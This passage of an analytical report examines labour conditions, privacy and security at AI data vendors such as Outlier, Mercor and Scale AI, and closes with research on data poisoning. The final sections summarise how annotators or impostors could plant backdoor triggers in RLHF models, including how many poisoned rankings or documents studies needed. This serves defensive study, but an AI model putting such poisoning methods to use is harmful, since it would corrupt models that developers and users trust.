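for each hour at the computer. Only 22 respondents had worked out such a figure for themselves, and 73% of them believed that they had earned less than the minimum wage at some point.

Conditions on Outlier look similar in Europe. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes a report by two research groups, DiPLab and Reversing.Works, published on 15 October 2026 and based on 35 interviews. Most of the interviewees had degrees and lived in expensive countries. They earned about €1,200 a month on average, 30% less than the cost of living. Outlier released tasks in batches. The first worker to click on a task got it, and the others waited unpaid. Tasks typically had a limit of about 20 minutes, and pay fell by half for anyone who took longer. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that the outsourcing companies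 that manage the human work behind AI face accusations of underpayment and wage theft.

Most data workers live in countries with lower wages. Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, interviewed 38 of them for a study that narrowed from Latin America to Venezuela, where most of them lived, and also analysed web traffic and the instructions workers receive. Posada argues that the industry depends on existing inequality within and between countries. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, argues that high youth unemployment and weak regulation make it easy to outsource data work on a large scale to South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Workers with few other ways to earn money are poorly placed to refuse a task or complain about it.

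The contracts can make complaining even harder. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, cites a 2024 Intercept Brasil investigation into a platform that Google used. The platform required workers to give up their right to take legal action together. In the American survey, one Digitive worker said that secrecy agreements prevented people from describing their work in enough detail on a résumé. Laboratories use such agreements to keep unreleased models from being discussed in public, but a worker who has signed one may also hesitate to tell an outsider that the model is unsafe.

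Because these studies use small, non-random samples, they are better evidence of how the work operates than of how common each problem is. Still, American and European workers independently described unpaid waiting and strict time limits, so these problems are unlikely to come from one bad project.

### Do poor conditions weaken security?

Workers' conditions may affect security in four ways, each leading from a working condition to a leak, a corrupted model or an unreported fault. The conditions are fairly well documented, but the resulting harm is at best plausible, and in places nobody has tested it. Conscientious workers can face the same pressures, so the argument doesn't depend on badly paid people being dishonest.

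**Paying by volume rewards shortcuts.** Of the 160 Americans, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short for accurate work. Many earn an hourly wage, but it works like a fixed price per task if the employer won't pay for extra time. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check that a YouTube video, which could be three hours long, broke no rules. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. Some Telus raters earn $14 an hour, so taking twice as long cuts their real rate to $7.

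A model that learns from rushed judgements may be less accurate or less safe, but the survey didn't measure this. Direct evidence of shortcuts in labelling comes later. The effect could be small if the developer collects several judgements of each answer and the errors cancel out, but they won't cancel out if the time limit makes everyone skip the same part of the video.

A former Outlier worker who did red-teaming had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. Companies often pay security researchers on similar terms, rewarding them for the flaws they find, and this does turn up real flaws. But a worker who can't afford two unpaid hours will probably try the attacks most likely to succeed, and may report a trivial failure just before time runs out. The developer could then receive plenty of reports while difficult attacks go untested.

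**Accounts can be sold.** AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, with an advertisement showing the dashboard of an Outlier account. A European account would be valuable to someone in a country where the platform offers less work or pays less for it.

When a worker sells an account, the vendor has checked the seller's identity and skills, but the work is done by the account's buyer, who hasn't signed the secrecy agreement and can read whatever the project shows its workers. As at Fireworks, a valid login makes an unauthorised person look authorised. Most buyers presumably want the wages. Someone could plausibly buy an account to steal from a laboratory or sabotage a model, but this is untested, and AlgorithmWatch's evidence of a market doesn't establish that anyone has done so.

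**High turnover leaves access open.** The respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and only 21% had been there for more than three. This suggests high turnover but doesn't measure it, because a company that has just doubled its workforce will have many recent recruits even if nobody leaves.

If a project employs 1,000 people who stay for a year on average, it has to close about 1,000 accounts a year. If it misses 1% of them, ten former workers can still log in. None of these studies counted such accounts, so the link between turnover and former workers keeping access is untested.

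The survey contains some evidence against it. Nearly a third of respondents had had an account suspended, often by an automated system. One Outlier worker lost access for three months and got it back only because a manager intervened. Platforms can clearly shut people out quickly, and may do so too readily. Forgotten access seems more likely in a chain like Google's, where a staffing firm knows that a rater has left but another company runs the software. Word of the departure then has to pass between companies linked by two contracts before anyone closes the account.

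**Fear of dismissal stops people reporting faults.** A Digitive worker in Texas who found violent material distressing felt unable to complain because "I could be let go at any moment." Most of the people quoted asked for anonymity in case their employers retaliated. 86% said the standards they had to meet were somewhat or very unclear, so they might not know whether raising a problem would count against them.

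Workers notice faults. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. The developer would want to hear this, even though it is only one person's estimate. In our earlier example, a worker saw that the guidelines treated two spinal injuries as the same, but had nobody to tell. Even workers who have somebody to tell might stay silent out of fear.

Fear plausibly reduces the number of reports, but this is hard to test because missing reports leave no record. Many workers do use the channels they have. More than 60% of respondents had at least occasionally skipped a task or escalated it because they had too little time. Skipping protects the worker's record, but the next worker gets the same task with the same faulty instructions.

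Researchers could test this argument fairly by giving similar workers the same task under different conditions, such as hourly pay and pay per item, with known errors hidden in the material. The difference in errors caught would show how much the conditions matter. The American survey asked workers about their experience but did not make this comparison.

### What the vendors say

Vendors present the work as flexible. According to Carrer, Outlier's job advertisements still promise work from anywhere, at any time, with no minimum hours. Many workers value this flexibility. In the American survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and interviewees said working from home let them earn money despite illness or caring duties. One Telus worker thought the job "could be perfect" if the company dealt with its problems. But flexibility is less useful when tasks appear without warning and go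 to whoever clicks first. Some people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk left their computers on so they could start work at three in the morning.

The European interviewees recalled that Outlier's recruitment campaigns promised up to $30 or $40 an hour. In the American figures, independent contractors earned a median of about $21 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees, which gives some support to the idea that contractors earn more. However, these contractors have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay, and 56% of them said they had trained without pay. Even an accurate advertised rate could therefore be well above what a worker earns per hour once unpaid time is counted.

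Vendors respond to the sale of worker accounts with identity checks. After noyb criticised its monitoring, Scale AI told Reuters on 28 October that it needed such tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026). The reply has some force, since people could easily use accounts they had bought if the vendor never checked who was using them. But each check also collects information about workers that the vendor must then protect.

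### Five complaints about Outlier

noyb is a non-profit organisation in Vienna that brings cases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. On 27 October 2026 it filed five complaints against Scale AI: two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that each concerns one Outlier worker. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single authority leads the cases, and the four could reach different conclusions. None has ruled yet. Scale AI calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate."

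noyb alleges that Outlier uses trackers without valid consent. A tracker is a piece of code in a web page that reports a visitor's activity to another company. The Dutch complaint includes a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, with connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. According to the French complaint, a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input, and sent data every few seconds.

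The DiPLab report counted 16 tracking tools, while Reuters found as many as 19 in the complaints. Both counts could be right, because a site can load different trackers on different pages and dates. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the researchers believed the records were detailed enough to replay a work session.

If that is right, confidential work is at risk as well as the workers' privacy. A worker's keystrokes on Outlier may include a prompt for an unreleased model or a correction to a medical summary. A tool that recorded them could give an analytics company a copy of material the worker had promised to keep secret. The complaints are about the workers' own data and don't establish that this happened. Whether it did depends on which fields the tool recorded and whether it masked their contents.

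noyb also objects to the identity checks. Outlier uses a company called Persona to verify workers, and the complaints allege that workers had to repeat the checks. Popular AI found that Scale AI's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. Someone who tried Outlier for a week could therefore have an identity document on file two years later.

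Four of the workers asked Scale AI what data it held about them and got no answer, according to noyb. If so, they can't tell what personal data could be stolen.

Some projects record workers' screens as well. A Scale AI notice from August 2026 describes a tool that takes an image about once a minute and can sometimes record video. The images may show other tabs, private messages or information about third parties. If a data worker spent 20 minutes on a policyholder's hospital letter, the tool would take about 20 images of it. Scale AI says it normally deletes images after seven days and video after 90, with exceptions such as investigations. The tool can't record sound, webcam footage or keystrokes that don't appear on the screen. These limits apply only to this tool, not to the trackers or Persona's face checks.

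Scale AI said publicly that its practices require consent and that workers switch on the recording tool themselves. Its notice, however, gives "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the company's legal basis for screen monitoring under the GDPR. This basis requires weighing the company's needs against the workers' rights. Workers may refuse, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require the tool.

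Fraud prevention justifies some of this collection much better than the rest. A face check can help show that the account's owner is doing the work, although someone who sells an account could keep taking selfies for the buyer. It is harder to see how letting LinkedIn or Facebook learn which pages a worker opens helps prevent fraud. Scale AI's privacy policy lists marketing as a reason for sharing personal information with social media and advertising networks.

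Even the justified checks create a collection of faces, identity documents and pictures of clients' work that would be valuable to thieves. Intruders have already broken into data vendors, and workers can't change their faces after a theft as they could a password. noyb puts the number of Outlier workers at more than 900,000, though it isn't known how many have gone through each kind of check.

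## What leaks through the firms and people who label data?

A data vendor such as Scale AI holds confidential information from three groups. Its workers have given it identity documents, interviews and pay details. Its clients, the AI laboratories, have told it how they train their models. Some of the material it labels comes from people who use the clients' products, such as the patient in the insurer's hospital letter. A safeguard for one group may not protect the others. Blacking out the patient's name, for example, does not stop a thief from taking the labelling guidelines or a worker's passport.

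### The Mercor breach

Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, recruits specialists such as doctors, lawyers and engineers to produce training data. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). In March 2026 Mercor was among the companies that installed the malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stole credentials from the computers they ran on.

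Mercor acknowledged the incident on 31 March but would not yet discuss whether anyone had taken data. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) notes that it was the first organisation to confirm that this series of attacks had harmed it. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers dated 25 June, confirmed that an intruder had reached some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and had downloaded data. The intruder's access outlasted the malicious software by days, so the stolen credentials probably kept working. According to research Hartman cites, TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, automatically tests which stolen credentials still work, then starts exploring the victim's cloud accounts within 24 hours, so a company that took two days to replace its keys could have been too late.

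The letter wrongly calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", perhaps through confusion with Trivy, the scanner that the attackers had compromised earlier. The copy that Massachusetts published has a blank where each recipient's letter would list the types of data taken. In a public statement the same day, Mercor (2026) said the breach affected "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and reported no evidence of fraud. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* adds that no employee data was involved, but Mercor's "experts" are mostly contractors, whom that statement doesn't cover.

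Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money for it, claimed much more. It listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. These add up to slightly more than the four terabytes most reports give. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that samples published by the gang appeared to include messages from Slack, Mercor's workplace chat service, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but they can't confirm the total. The Next Web presents the four terabytes as Mercor's finding, but Mercor's letter gives no volume. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, although researchers think it was working with TeamPCP.

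Mercor's own documents make part of the claim plausible. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* found that the company stores recordings and transcripts of its AI-led interviews. Mercor's privacy policy also lists work histories, images from interviews and account credentials. An intruder with wide access could have found all of these, but the policy doesn't show which ones the intruder downloaded.

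The lawsuits make a third set of claims. Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a proposed class action on 1 April. Her complaint alleges that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That would be about 0.8% of five million, so Mercor could be right about a "very limited subset" and still have lost the records of tens of thousands of people.

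By 22 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to Bindley (2026), in *USA*, an extract from a Wall Street Journal article. Some of the allegations concern security, including the loss of facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Others concern how Mercor itself used data before the theft. Plaintiffs allege that it monitored contractors and passed the results to clients, trained AI on recorded job interviews, and shared background checks in breach of federal rules. These claims could succeed even if the security claims fail. Mercor calls the claims speculative and was still contesting them when Teiss wrote, after the June statement.

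Some claims against Mercor may not reach a court. ClaimsHero, which is recruiting clients for these cases, points out that the company's worker agreement sends disputes to arbitration, where an arbitrator decides instead of a judge. ClaimsHero is therefore bringing many individual claims at once. Arbitration is usually private, so the best evidence of what the intruder took may never become public.

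Mercor offered affected workers two years of credit monitoring if they enrolled by 1 October. Credit monitoring can warn workers that someone has applied for a loan in their name, but it would help much less against a thief who used an interview recording to imitate their face or voice.

### How one vendor exposed rival laboratories

Meta was worried about its methods as well as the workers' data. Suppose a laboratory finds that its model confuses two spinal injuries. It orders 5,000 corrected hospital letters from a data vendor, and sends a guideline explaining how the injuries differ and a scoring sheet that heavily penalises invented diagnoses. A rival that obtained these documents would learn where the model is weak and how the laboratory is trying to fix it, and could order the same work without paying for the experiments that led to it.

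The Next Web says the breach may have exposed labelling rules, training strategies and criteria for choosing data. It argues that competitors can copy a dataset more easily than a method. That seems right for a method as a whole, since a data vendor doesn't normally hold a laboratory's training code or weights. But written guidelines are the easiest part of a method to copy, and vendors need them to do the work.

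Sharing a vendor makes these losses happen together. Suppose four laboratories each use one vendor, and any vendor has a 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year. If the laboratories use separate vendors whose leaks are independent, the chance that all four lose their secrets in the same year is

0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006, or about one in 160,000

If four laboratories share a vendor that holds all their secrets in one place, and that vendor has a 5% chance of being breached, there is a 5% chance that all four lose their secrets at once. Each laboratory's own risk would also be 5% with a separate, equally secure vendor, so none has an obvious reason to avoid the vendor its rivals use. In practice the shared vendor is probably at greater risk, because a thief can steal four laboratories' secrets with one break-in.

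A laboratory doesn't solve this by hiring more vendors. If it gives the same guidelines to four vendors, the chance that at least one of them leaks is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

It is still unclear whether any laboratory's methods left Mercor. In April Nolan wrote that reports of the breach exposing clients' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed. Teiss reports Mercor's explanation that the effect on customer data was limited because many customers run projects on their own platforms, which would have kept much of their material out of the intruder's reach. However, this explanation doesn't cover every customer, and people may discuss a project in Slack even if the work happens elsewhere. Mercor shared each customer's findings privately with that customer, so outsiders can't compare them.

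Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, as a spokesman later confirmed, and eventually ended the relationship, which Teiss attributes to Meta's security review after the incident. OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated. According to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*, the company was checking whether its training data had been exposed and said that its users' data was unaffected. Anthropic declined to comment when Bindley asked. The laboratories may have reacted differently because they kept different things at Mercor, or because they judged the same risk differently, so what Meta and OpenAI did is not good evidence of what the intruder took.

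Mercor kept growing after it lost Meta as a customer. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was in early talks with investors at twice its October 2025 valuation of $10 billion, and still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. It plans to open an office in Asia next year and seek customers there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If that succeeds, one company could hold instructions from competing laboratories in the United States and China, and another breach could expose them all.

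### Scale AI's open documents

A vendor can expose the same kinds of secret without an attacker. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had managed work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals from Google, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

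The same documents that exposed the clients' methods also exposed contractors' details, including email addresses and information about pay. Anyone with the right link could edit some of the files, so a stranger or a careless colleague could have changed a worker's instructions.

Contractors called the system of open links "incredibly janky," but it is convenient when a project has thousands of workers who come and go. The vendor doesn't have to approve an account for each new worker and remove it when they leave. However, a link keeps working for people who have left and for anyone they forward it to.

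Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from publicly sharing documents from systems it manages. A New York Post article that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted found no indication that the open files had led to a breach. This is only mildly reassuring, because people can open a public link without identifying themselves. Google and xAI had not responded to the Post by publication, and Meta declined to comment.

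Drecksler (2025), in *Scale AI’s Use of Public Google Docs Exposes Client and Contractor Data*, notes that the reports followed Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI. Scale AI therefore held Google's manuals when one of Google's competitors had just bought a large stake in it. Switching off public links keeps strangers out, but an investor might still learn about a client's work. The client would need separate assurances, such as a contract that bars the vendor's owners from seeing its projects.

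### Photographs from test vacuum cleaners

Users' data can leak through the labelling work itself. In December 2022, Eileen Guo described an early case in the MIT Technology Review article *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*. Guo had obtained 15 screenshots recorded by robot vacuum cleaners inside people's homes. One showed the woman, and another showed a child lying on the floor.

iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, collected the images in 2020 with development versions of a new model. The company wanted the robots to recognise furniture and other obstacles, so it needed people to label what the cameras had seen. It sent images to Scale AI, whose workers included people in Venezuela. Some of them posted screenshots in private groups on Facebook, Discord and other sites. The woman's picture had thus passed from iRobot to a data vendor, then to a worker, and then to people with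 no part in the project.

iRobot said that the machines were special test versions, used by employees and paid testers who had signed agreements stating that the robots would send video to the company for training. It also expected testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from the rooms where the robot worked. Some testers later told MIT Technology Review that they felt misled. People who agreed to send video to the company may not have expected a stranger on another continent to look at it.

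At least two controls were missing or had failed. iRobot or Scale AI could have removed pictures of people before labelling, since workers can outline a sofa without seeing who is in the room. They could also have made the images harder to copy. A secrecy agreement forbade workers to share the pictures but could not prevent them from doing so. iRobot said it was ending its relationship with the provider responsible for the leak, but this could not recover the screenshots.

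### Conversations with Meta AI

People who review chatbot conversations can see intimate and identifying information about users. In August 2025 Business Insider interviewed four contract workers who had read real conversations between people and Meta's AI assistants. They had found the work through Scale AI's platform, Outlier, and a competitor, Alignerr. The workers described seeing names, phone numbers, email addresses, selfies and explicit pictures. Some users had treated the chatbot as a friend, a therapist or a romantic partner.

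Meta collected the conversations and workers read them as part of their normal duties, so users' privacy depended on the discretion of strangers. Nobody broke in, and the interviews didn't show that a worker had posted a conversation online. Two of the workers said they saw unredacted personal details more often than in similar work for other technology companies. If so, Meta could have removed more of those details before review, although the comparison rests on two people's experience.

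Meta's terms for AI services warned users that it might review their conversations and that the reviewers might be human, but someone confiding in a chatbot is unlikely to have read those terms. Meta replied that it limits what personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle any they find. The workers whom Business Insider interviewed evidently still saw identifying details.

The insurer's policyholder is in a weaker position than the testers, who knew about the robot, or the users, who knew they were typing to Meta AI. A patient whose hospital letter accompanies a claim may not know that an AI model reads it.

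### What can a worker do without seeing?

Vendors and their clients can limit these leaks by removing details before labelling, controlling where workers handle the material, and dividing it so that nobody sees all of it. Each measure makes the work worse or intrudes on the workers.

**Redaction** means removing or disguising sensitive details before a worker sees them. Software can find most names and addresses in a hospital letter, but small error rates add up. Suppose a letter contains ten identifying details, and the software finds each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that it finds them all is

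0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about 40% of letters would still contain at least one. Even a perfectly redacted letter can identify someone if the story is unusual, such as an injury to the only vet in a small town.

Stricter redaction removes information the worker needs. If the software deletes every date, nobody can mark which one is the date of the injury. It could instead move all the dates in a letter by the same number of days, which hides the real dates but keeps their order and the gaps between them. The insurer's model would then learn from sensible examples. Other tasks have no such solution. A worker can't judge whether a chatbot answered a question about somebody's rash without the picture of it.

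Redaction can also add another supplier. If the developer rents a model to find the names, that model's provider receives the original letter. The developer can avoid this by running the redaction software on its own machines.

**A controlled environment** keeps the material on the client's computers. Workers see it through a remote screen, with copying, downloading and printing switched off. This protects clients' methods as well as users' data, and if Mercor's explanation is right, it is the main reason the breach did limited damage to Mercor's customers. It also puts the client in charge of closing accounts when a project ends. But workers can still photograph the screen, so the most sensitive projects might need a supervised room where phones are forbidden.

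Supervised rooms exclude people who need to work from home, including some of the disabled workers in the American survey. They also exclude specialists who live too far away. A developer that wants spinal surgeons to check its hospital letters may have to choose between a few generalists in a secure office and experienced surgeons at home.

Monitoring home workers' screens is the usual compromise. As with Outlier's screenshots, however, it intrudes on the workers and leaves the vendor with new copies of the material outside the controlled environment. A tool that recorded only attempts to copy or download would intrude less, but it would not detect a worker photographing the screen with a phone.

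**Splitting tasks** means giving different parts of the material to different workers. One could check the patient's details while another checks the diagnosis, so neither can connect the two. The software that assigns the work has to keep the parts apart. If it deals the four parts of a letter at random among 100 workers, the chance that they all go to different people is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94

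and in the other 6% of cases somebody gets at least two. Keeping a record of who has seen which letter prevents this, as long as the parts don't carry a claim number that workers could use to match them among themselves.

Splitting a document between workers lowers the quality of the labels when the meaning of one part depends on another. A hospital letter might mention a suspected fracture on its first page and rule it out on the last. A worker who sees only the first page will record an injury the patient never had. Splitting the guidelines likewise protects the laboratory's methods, but workers who know only their own part are less likely to notice that the instructions as a whole confuse two injuries.

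Task splitting also does little against a break-in at the vendor if the vendor stores all the parts. None of these controls protects the workers' own records, and the best defence there is to store less data. A vendor could check a worker's passport once, record that the worker passed, and delete the image. An intruder could then no longer steal the image, but the vendor would have no photograph to help it detect someone else using the account after buying it.

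## Can annotators or impostors corrupt a model?

Someone who buys a data worker's account can read confidential material and could also damage a model, because whatever they type or click may go into its next version. The account's honest owner could also damage the model by misreading a letter.

Suppose a hospital letter mentions a suspected wrist fracture and later rules it out, but the label in the training data is "fracture". The label could come from an honest error by a worker who misread the letter, or a shortcut by one who pasted it into a chatbot and copied the answer. It could also come from fraud by someone who lied about being a nurse to get the job and then clicked at random, or data poisoning by someone who chose the wrong answer on purpose so that the model would learn it. Nobody can tell which from the label alone, though the person's other labels may reveal the cause. The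 cause matters because a defence that works against careless people can fail against a patient saboteur.

### What one bad label can change

When a developer fine-tunes a model on labelled examples, training pushes the model towards each label. In a dataset of 5,000 hospital letters, one wrong label for a fracture hardly matters if thousands of other fractures are labelled correctly. A wrong label matters more for a rare subject. If only five of the letters describe a certain spinal injury, one wrong label is 0.02% of the dataset but a fifth of its examples of that injury.

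Rankings have a less direct effect, because the main model learns from them only through the second model that predicts workers' choices. This second model is called the reward model, and the whole process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model gives each answer a score r, and its training treats the gap between two scores as a prediction of which answer a worker would choose:

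P(worker prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If nine out of ten workers prefer summary A to summary B, the reward model fits their votes best when it scores A higher by ln(9/1) ≈ 2.2. If one of the nine switches to B, the best-fitting gap shrinks to ln(8/2) ≈ 1.4, so the model still scores A higher.

Developers don't always have several people judge each example. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) uses a public Anthropic dataset in which a single worker chose each prompt and ranked the two answers to it. Because no one else ranked the same answers, only rankings of similar answers could counteract a bad one.

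If three workers each misjudge 10% of items and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. Asking more workers doesn't correct mistakes they share, such as those caused by the faulty guidelines on spinal injuries.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

Low pay and tight time limits encourage workers to take shortcuts, and chatbots have made this much easier. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave an early estimate of how many workers used chatbots. They paid people on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and received 46 different summaries from 44 workers. They then ran the summaries through a classifier they had trained on older summaries by people and new ones by ChatGPT.

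The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) more likely than not to be AI-written and 15 (33%) at least 98% likely, so the researchers estimated the share at 33–46%. Keystroke records gave some support, because the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. The share could be much lower among workers who outline dents in photographs.

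The answer depends heavily on which platform supplies the workers. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. In the basic survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

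Asking people not to use AI may help a little. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use it, compared with four out of 50 who were not asked, a difference that could easily be chance. When they blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%. People who wanted to finish quickly gave careless answers instead, and 29.4% of the responses were of very low quality, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

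Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and people answering a five-minute survey are not the specialists that AI laboratories hire. Evidence about the laboratories' own workers is mostly anecdotal. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The dismissals show that some workers use AI, but not how many do so undetected.

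Reviewers who check other contractors' work look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and unusually fast completion. An internal document that Cox obtained tells them not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and not to tell workers what made them suspicious. Fast completion may be a poor clue. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

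Buyers of the data sometimes let AI-written answers through. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers had noticed AI-written responses. Six of the 44 kept them without special treatment. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed them more often, which suggests some less experienced researchers are missing them.

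A chatbot's label isn't necessarily worse than a tired person's. The larger problem is that workers who use the same chatbot stop making independent mistakes. Suppose a chatbot misreads a letter that people would read correctly, and each of three workers has a 33% chance of using it. The probability that at least two of them submit its wrong answer is

3 × 0.33² × 0.67 + 0.33³ ≈ 0.25

With an 8% chance per worker, the figure is 1.8%. On many letters, the developer may be getting only one opinion when it believes it has paid for three, and that opinion comes from a model with much the same weaknesses as the one the developer is trying to correct.

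### Spam, rented accounts and false identities

Some people don't attempt the work. Futurism, citing an Inc. magazine report based on internal Scale AI documents, describes a programme in which experts were supposed to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and text from GPT models. The spammers often still got paid. This suggests that Scale AI checked the work too late or didn't act on what it found, but it doesn't show how much of the spam Google used in training.

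Some people do the work under someone else's name. AlgorithmWatch investigated the black market in Outlier accounts, which are rented as well as sold. When an account is rented, its owner and the person who does the tasks share the pay. One worker in Kenya said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. Workers hide their location by routing their traffic through a home internet connection in the right country.

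One dealer told the reporters that he obtained ten false accounts a day, and another said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. These dealers have reasons to exaggerate. When the reporters paid $100 for an account, the seller demanded more money and never delivered the account, so part of this market may exist only to cheat buyers. The blocked accounts, if real, show that Outlier catches some of the fraud. Outlier said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it looks for suspicious behaviour afterwards. It did not directly say whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks.

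An identity check is weak if the person being checked is part of the fraud. The FBI's 13 October alert, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), warns that North Korean workers pay Americans to appear on camera, attend job interviews and verify fraudulent identities for them. The alert concerns remote IT jobs, but a data vendor that relies on a video call and a passport could be deceived in the same way. The FBI advises companies to combine several checks and continue them throughout a person's employment, because no single sign is reliable.

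Network records can suggest that the same people control several accounts. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of participants in their basic survey on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. This could mean that a few people answered many times, though unrelated people can also share a provider or an office network.

Random answers from impostors who only want wages make a dataset noisier and waste the developer's money, but they don't bias the model in any particular direction.

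### How much bad data have experiments needed?

A poisoner has a specific goal, often to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a certain word or phrase, called the trigger. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious data worker trying to plant a trigger that would stop a model from refusing harmful requests. They corrupted part of a dataset of about 42,500 rankings and trained models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Corrupting 0.5% of the rankings (212) cut the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy without the trigger barely changed.

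Corrupting the main model was much harder. Its behaviour changed only when about 5% of the rankings, roughly 2,100 in this dataset, were bad. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic needed 3%. Rando and Tramèr consider 5% probably impractical for a real attacker. They suggest that RLHF may resist poisoning because it must already work with rankings from honest workers who often disagree.

Their simulated worker also had advantages that a real one might lack. The worker both wrote the prompts and ranked the answers, the developer reused those prompts in the final stage of training, and nobody checked the work. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker can change only the rankings, not the prompts or the answers. Even so, its method could often reproduce the effect of a given attack with fewer changed rankings, so the number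 of changed rankings can understate the danger.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. *RLHFPoison* (2023) reversed rankings to try to make a model write longer answers, which would cost more for a customer that pays by the token. Carefully chosen reversals worked much better than random ones. A developer that measures a 5% error rate therefore can't tell how much harm to expect without knowing whether the errors have a pattern.

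In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which changed how researchers think about the number of poisoned documents an attack needs. The team trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using more text for the larger models, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

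The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed is roughly constant, large models are easier to poison, because a bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert them.

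These documents represented public web pages, which no data worker needs to touch. But Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, which developers often buy from contractors. The number of bad examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

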